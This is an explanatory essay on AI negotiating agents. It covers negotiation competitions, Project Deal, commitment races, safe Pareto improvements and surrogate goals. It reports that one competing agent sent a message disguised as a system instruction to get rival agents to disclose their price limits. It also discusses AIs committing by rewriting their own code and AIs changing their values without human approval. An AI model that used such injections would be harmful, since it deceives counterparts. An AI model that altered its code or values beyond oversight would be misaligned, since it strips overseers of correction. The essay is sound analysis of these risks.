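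The competition's most quoted failure was "The Art of the Deal", an agent that was both cold and dominant. Its author told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else and then extract as much value as it could. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value, which suggests that an AI negotiator can be firm about money without driving its counterpart away.

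Participants chose their own styles, so the warm prompts may also have been better in ways the scores didn't measure. Warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1% of the variation in agents' gains across negotiations. More importantly, a dominant prompt doesn't necessarily set a hard limit. A seller's agent can open at $25,000, argue fiercely and still have permission to accept $18,500. The main analysis also compared each agent's scores with its results across all its counterparts, so it doesn't test Chicken's central prediction that talks fail when both sides are hard. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose experiments that would set the warmth and dominance of both sides and try every pairing. The same method could vary price limits.

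Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. In the car sale, the buyer loses only $1,000 by walking away from a price of $21,000. If his alternative cost $30,000, walking away would cost him $9,000, and he would probably put up with a rude seller. Vaccaro and Curhan cite an experiment in which expressing anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives.

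### Aggressive instructions in Project Deal

In Project Deal, the market among Anthropic's staff, asking for tough bargaining made no measurable difference. Some participants wanted their agents to be friendly, while others wanted them to negotiate hard and open with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude judge from the interviews who had asked for aggression, then compared results across four parallel runs of the market.

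Aggressive sellers were an estimated 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.43), and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 18. Their goods sold for roughly $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The choice of model mattered more. For the same item, a seller using Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more than one using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and a buyer using Opus paid $2.45 less.

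Adjusting for asking prices is reasonable if the aggressive sellers owned better things. But a high asking price can also be part of hard-line instructions, and then the adjustment removes some of the effect being studied. The adjusted comparison is closer to a test of how the agents were told to negotiate than of the price limits they were given. Anthropic also did not assign the instructions at random.

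The two studies' results may differ because of how agents met. In the competition, each pair had to bargain, and if one agent walked out, both lost that deal for good. In Project Deal, agents could choose among more than 500 listed items, and someone who gave up on a stubborn seller could look elsewhere. Project Deal also measured whether an item sold at all, so an item still counted as sold if the seller's agent drove off two buyers before finding a third. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* fits this explanation, because a rejected proposal does little harm if there is another chance to trade, and its statistical agents extracted the highest surplus even though they were often rejected.

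Differences between the two settings may also explain the results. In Project Deal, employees traded real belongings with colleagues at a median price of $12, and one of them wanted above all to seem nice. The competition had no real goods but ranked the entrants against one another. The newer Claude models may also have softened harsh instructions more than GPT-4o-mini did, although Anthropic doubts that its agents followed instructions poorly, since one of them haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its principal had asked. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so these explanations are inferences. Project Deal may also have been too small to detect an effect.

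### Whether principals choose hard mandates

The mandate game predicts losses only if many principals take a hard line. The competition suggests that rivalry pushes them to do so. After the preliminary round, participants learned how their agents had done compared with others and could revise their prompts. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, the revised prompts were on average more dominant and less warm, even though warmth went with more deals.

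Principals may also give AI negotiators hard-line instructions because the agents might be tricked into revealing their limits. One of the competition's most successful agents at claiming value sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction. According to MIT Sloan, the message asked them to list their offers from opening to best and final, and promised that the sender would not see the answers. Many systems are better protected than these agents were, but a seller who worries about such tricks has a reason to tell her agent that her minimum is $21,000 when it is really $18,000, so that the agent can't reveal her true limit.

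Experiments by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch suggest the opposite. People acted more fairly in bargaining games when they played through an agent they had programmed, according to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026). The review suggests that programming an agent in advance works as a commitment and keeps people from reacting emotionally to what others do during the game. It also reports that in group games where everyone loses if the group misses a shared target, groups succeeded more often when people chose or programmed agents than when they played without them. However, individual gains were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play without an agent.

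Fairer instructions can raise or lower the risk of an impasse. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who tells an agent to offer half makes a deal more likely. A responder who tells an agent to reject anything under 40% is also upholding fairness, but that agent will turn down money the responder might have accepted in person.

Later work gives less reason to expect fairness. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which delegation made dishonest behaviour more likely, especially when people could leave the dishonesty implicit in how they set up the agent. They also cite a review of more than 160 studies with computer players, in which people behaved more selfishly towards the computers and sometimes learned to exploit them. In other experiments, people expected artificial partners to be as cooperative as humans and took advantage of them. In Chicken, a hard mandate is the better choice for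 a principal who expects the other side's AI negotiator to give way. If the principals on both sides expect this, both will choose hard mandates and there will be no deal.

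## Committing too early, and proposals to limit the damage

A mandate can block a deal even when it demands very little, as when the seller held out for $20,000 and the buyer would go no higher than $19,540. The principals can resolve such a clash with a phone call if they can still change their instructions, but if the instructions are irrevocable, the sale fails and the car goes to the dealer. The problem here is when each side commits and whether it can take the commitment back.

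### The race to commit first

In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins if the other driver can still steer. The mandate game works the same way. If the seller binds her agent to a hard mandate and the buyer learns of this before he writes his own, his best reply is a moderate mandate. He could do the same to her, so each has a reason to commit first.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what happens when agents act on this reason. His agents choose only by expected consequences and disregard how a situation came about. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. An agent gains by committing first against opponents like these. But a commitment influences only those who learn of it before they make their own, so two commitments made hours apart are in effect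 simultaneous if neither side knew of the other's.

The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. Neither was greedy, since the same two standards left the seller and the buyer only $460 apart.

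One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself permanently by altering its own code, which people can't do, and that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Another objection is that an AI that rushes into commitments would be too foolish to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. He was not certain that the problem was big. His post offers arguments and examples, not a formal model or data.

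Clifton adds that human overseers may also want to race to commit, and he is unsure whether transparency would help. It could let a country spot a rival's doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But it could also encourage commitments, because a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out her steering wheel if the other driver can't see her do it. Today's AI negotiators likewise have less to gain from racing, because they can't easily prove what their mandates contain.

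### Two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has locked in, both may lock in 60% before either discovers that the demands add up to 120%.

Faster verification helps only if the AIs aren't racing to commit first. Suppose each locks in its demand at a random moment within the same hour. If verification takes six minutes, the chance that they act too close together for the second to see the first's commitment is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If it takes 36 seconds, the chance is about 2%. But if both AIs are racing, they will both act at the start of the hour, and even the 36-second check will finish too late.

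Each AI may prefer to keep its demand unconditional rather than make a conditional commitment, meaning one whose content depends on what the other side does or has committed to. A conditional commitment would let an AI demand 60% but back down if it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the other AI could exploit such a clause by making high demands.

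Waiting has the same drawback. Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, are bargaining, and Bob can inspect Alice's program before he commits. If Alice can tell that he has looked, her program can demand more, because looking suggests that he plans to adapt to her demand. If it demands 80% when he looks, Bob gets 20% for certain by looking. If he instead commits to 60% without looking, he gets 60% if Alice has demanded 40% or less, and nothing otherwise. Committing without looking is better on average if he thinks the chance of such a low demand is above one in three. Alice can reason the same way about Bob, and then both demand 60% and get nothing.

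Even if two AIs share a theory of rational choice, they may model the situation differently or consider different evidence about each other, so neither can safely infer the other's demand from its own.

This argument depends on whether the other side can detect flexibility and respond to it. If Alice can't tell whether Bob has looked, Bob should look. The argument therefore explains how capable agents could clash but doesn't show that they must, and it applies best to agents that can read one another's code.

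People can cause the same clash more crudely. A manager who fears that a rival is about to commit may hurriedly order her AI negotiator to hold out for 60% whatever happens, with no exception in case the rival has just given the same order. The Center worries about such hasty commitments, by AIs or their overseers, partly because they can prevent anyone from adding a remedy later.

### Careful commitments

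In his agenda, Clifton proposes what he calls "careful commitments". An agent in a commitment race threatens to do harm unless the other side gives up the whole prize. Under this proposal, it instead commits to carrying out the threat only if the other side refuses a particular split. Whether an agent would prefer this depends on the payoff it expects from the original game, which Clifton suggests estimating from the equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. In the mandate game, that equilibrium gives each side $1,500 on average. Any price between $19,500 and $20,500 gives both at least as much, and a price of $20,000 gives each $500 more.

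The two sides still have to name the same price. If the seller will accept only $20,400 and the buyer will pay only $19,600, there is no deal, although both would prefer either price to the original game. Clifton suggests that they could instead commit to a procedure, such as taking turns to make offers.

The $1,500 figure is itself open to question. Suppose each side thinks there is an 80% chance that the other has a moderate mandate. Each then expects to gain $2,400 on average from a hard mandate, so the seller wants at least $20,400, the buyer wants to pay at most $19,600, and no price satisfies both. Careful commitments work badly for people who expect to win the race, and these people are the most likely to enter it.

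### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how all sides bargain that leaves none worse off and some better off, whatever their original strategies were. It doesn't require the sides to agree on a fair price. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the idea for principals who can't put probabilities on how their delegates will play, so a change that is better only on average would not be enough.

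Fixing the price at $20,000 fails this test in the mandate game because a seller who would have won with a floor of $21,000 loses $1,000. Suppose instead that both principals add a clause that has a mediator set the price at $20,000 and charge each side $1,000 if their limits clash. Each side then gains $1,000 from a clash instead of nothing, and all other outcomes stay the same. If half of all mandates remain hard, each side's expected gain rises from $1,500 to $1,750.

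The Center's agenda gives an example in which far more is at stake. Two AIs, A and B, are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A's program demands a 50% share for A's values no matter what. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. Now suppose that each AI wraps its original program in a "renegotiation program", which takes these steps:

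1. It checks whether the other side also uses a renegotiation program. If not, it follows the original program.
2. If so, it makes its original demand, which is 50% for A and 80% for B.
3. If the demands clash, it proposes that both sides attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices.
4. If the two proposals match, it acts on them. If they don't, it goes back to the original program.

A and B still fight, and neither has lowered its demand, but nobody triggers the device. The simulated war described earlier is a more ambitious version. Both sides bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they honour the simulated result.

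Each side has to know that the other's program contains these steps. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) assumes that the programs can read each other's source code exactly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) looks at promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens, including "disarmament", a promise not to take certain actions. A promise not to use a doomsday device would be an example of disarmament.

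### Surrogate goals

Another safe Pareto improvement changes the target of a threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a rival who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about a business unless its owner leaves the local market. The owner gives his AI agent a surrogate goal, which is to care about preventing the rival from burning $100 exactly as much as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the owner loses nothing.

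Clifton gives the threatener a reason to choose the surrogate threat by making its loss from carrying out that threat slightly smaller. In his example, if the threatener carries out an ordinary threat, it loses 2 and the target loses 10. If it carries out the surrogate threat, it loses 1.9 and the target loses nothing, although the target's agent acts as if the loss were 10.

Clifton distinguishes threats against an AI delegate's objectives, such as threats to destroy its resources, from threats against its human overseer's ultimate values. Threats against the overseer's values might be much worse, so he wants research on how to steer threateners towards the delegate's objectives instead. Surrogate goals could do some of this steering, but an agent may come to protect its surrogate goal with another surrogate goal, and then another. Since each must be a more tempting target than the last,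 the principal could end up giving away much more.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to threats to burn money in the same way as ordinary threats. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. A simple prompt did poorly. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, did much better. Having the model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat and answer that in a fresh context worked about as well as fine-tuning. This translation method also had the fewest side effects, such as a model trying to save money from burning when nobody had made a threat.

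The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, which is out of date. More importantly, the threats were fixed text, so no threatener had to decide what to target. The experiment shows that an agent can act on a surrogate goal, but not that threateners would believe the agent had that goal and target it.

### Rules that shut out later remedies

Developers who have never heard of surrogate goals may still prevent an AI from adopting one. The Center imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. This is reasonable, because an AI free to rewrite its values may come to pursue something its overseers never wanted and can no longer correct. But if a war between AIs had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for when the change is a surrogate goal and the AI can't possibly check in with humans. It believes this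 would add very little risk of misalignment.

The exception may be riskier than that, because the AI itself would have to judge whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether all humans are really out of reach, at a moment when nobody could correct it. As long as people can be reached, the strict ban has little downside, because they can approve a surrogate goal themselves. Developers could therefore get much of the benefit by considering surrogate goals in advance, without loosening the ban.

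### Harder bargaining and rival proposals

The mediator clause in the car sale is safe if principals write the same mandates they would have written without it, but it can backfire because it may lead them to write harder ones. With the clause, a hard mandate earns $3,000 against a moderate counterpart and $1,000 against a hard one, while a moderate mandate earns $2,000 and $1,000. Principals therefore no longer lose anything by choosing a hard mandate. If they all do, every sale goes to the mediator and each side gets $1,000, which is less than the $1,500 they expected before the clause existed. Each principal would still be right to sign it, since a hard mandate without it earns nothing against another hard one.

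The Center discusses two conditions that might prevent this. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had refused to take part in the improvement. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known of that refusal before setting them. Someone who demands 60% from everybody, but would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a safety net, meets the participation condition but violates the foreknowledge one. So do the principals in the car market who turn hard because they expect most counterparts to have signed the clause. The Center has not settled whether the stricter foreknowledge condition is necessary, but the car example suggests that the participation condition is not always enough.

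DiGiovanni and colleagues address the narrower question of whether an agent would choose to renegotiate, given its beliefs about the others. If the other side won't renegotiate, or proposes something different, a renegotiation program does what the original program would have done. If the proposals match, the agent does at least as well as it would have under the original program. The only danger is that others will treat an agent worse for being willing to renegotiate, so the proof assumes that agents are certain this won't happen. DiGiovanni and colleagues find such punishment implausible, since the program treats those who refuse to renegotiate just as the original would. But in its later agenda, the Center points out that agents might act on cruder information and demand more from anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

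The sides may also favour different improvements, which would recreate the original problem. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. They propose that each assistant announce a set of outcomes it would accept instead of no meeting, and that both pick from the overlap. Each set may depend on the other assistant's program. Under further assumptions about beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents lose nothing by making their sets wide enough to guarantee everyone the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient agreement. Here that payoff is 1, which the third slot provides. An assistant can safely offer that slot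 because the other principal gets no more from it than from giving in.

The value of this guarantee depends on how bad a clash would be. In the car sale, a price of $18,000 is efficient but leaves the seller no better off than the dealer's offer would, so the guarantee gives her no more than an impasse does. It helps when a clash is worse than complete surrender, as with the doomsday device. The Center also thinks the algorithm behind the proof needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart risks little by pushing harder. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, though the Center has not formally confirmed it.

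Caspar Oesterheld argues that the justification for safe Pareto improvements has a gap, because a proof that a new strategy beats the default doesn't show that it beats the principal's other options. The business owner is better off with a surrogate goal than with his original agent, but he might do better still with an agent that never gives in to threats. Renegotiation is a partial answer, because a principal can add it to any program, including one that never gives in, without first establishing which program is best.

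### Evidence from people and current models

Doing away with commitments would probably make matters worse. Clifton cites a 2017 experiment by Quek in which people playing a war game went to war much more often when commitments were not enforceable. The experiment concerns whether people can rely on each other's commitments, so it doesn't test the commitment race, in which two sides bind themselves in ignorance of each other. It does suggest that any remedy should restrict dangerous commitments without weakening useful ones. Clifton observes that the law already does something similar, since it enforces contracts but typically doesn't let people bind themselves to a threat by asking to be locked up if they fail to carry it out.

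The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without outside help. It wants to reduce the chance that AIs or their overseers rule out these improvements by mistake, and it plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule them out, even at a user's request. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run such tests and what should count as a clear failure. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests and a benchmark under construction, but gives no figures. The Center says there that its small capacity has limited progress. In April, it had found that models mostly reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements even with substantial background material, though it called this evidence anecdotal.
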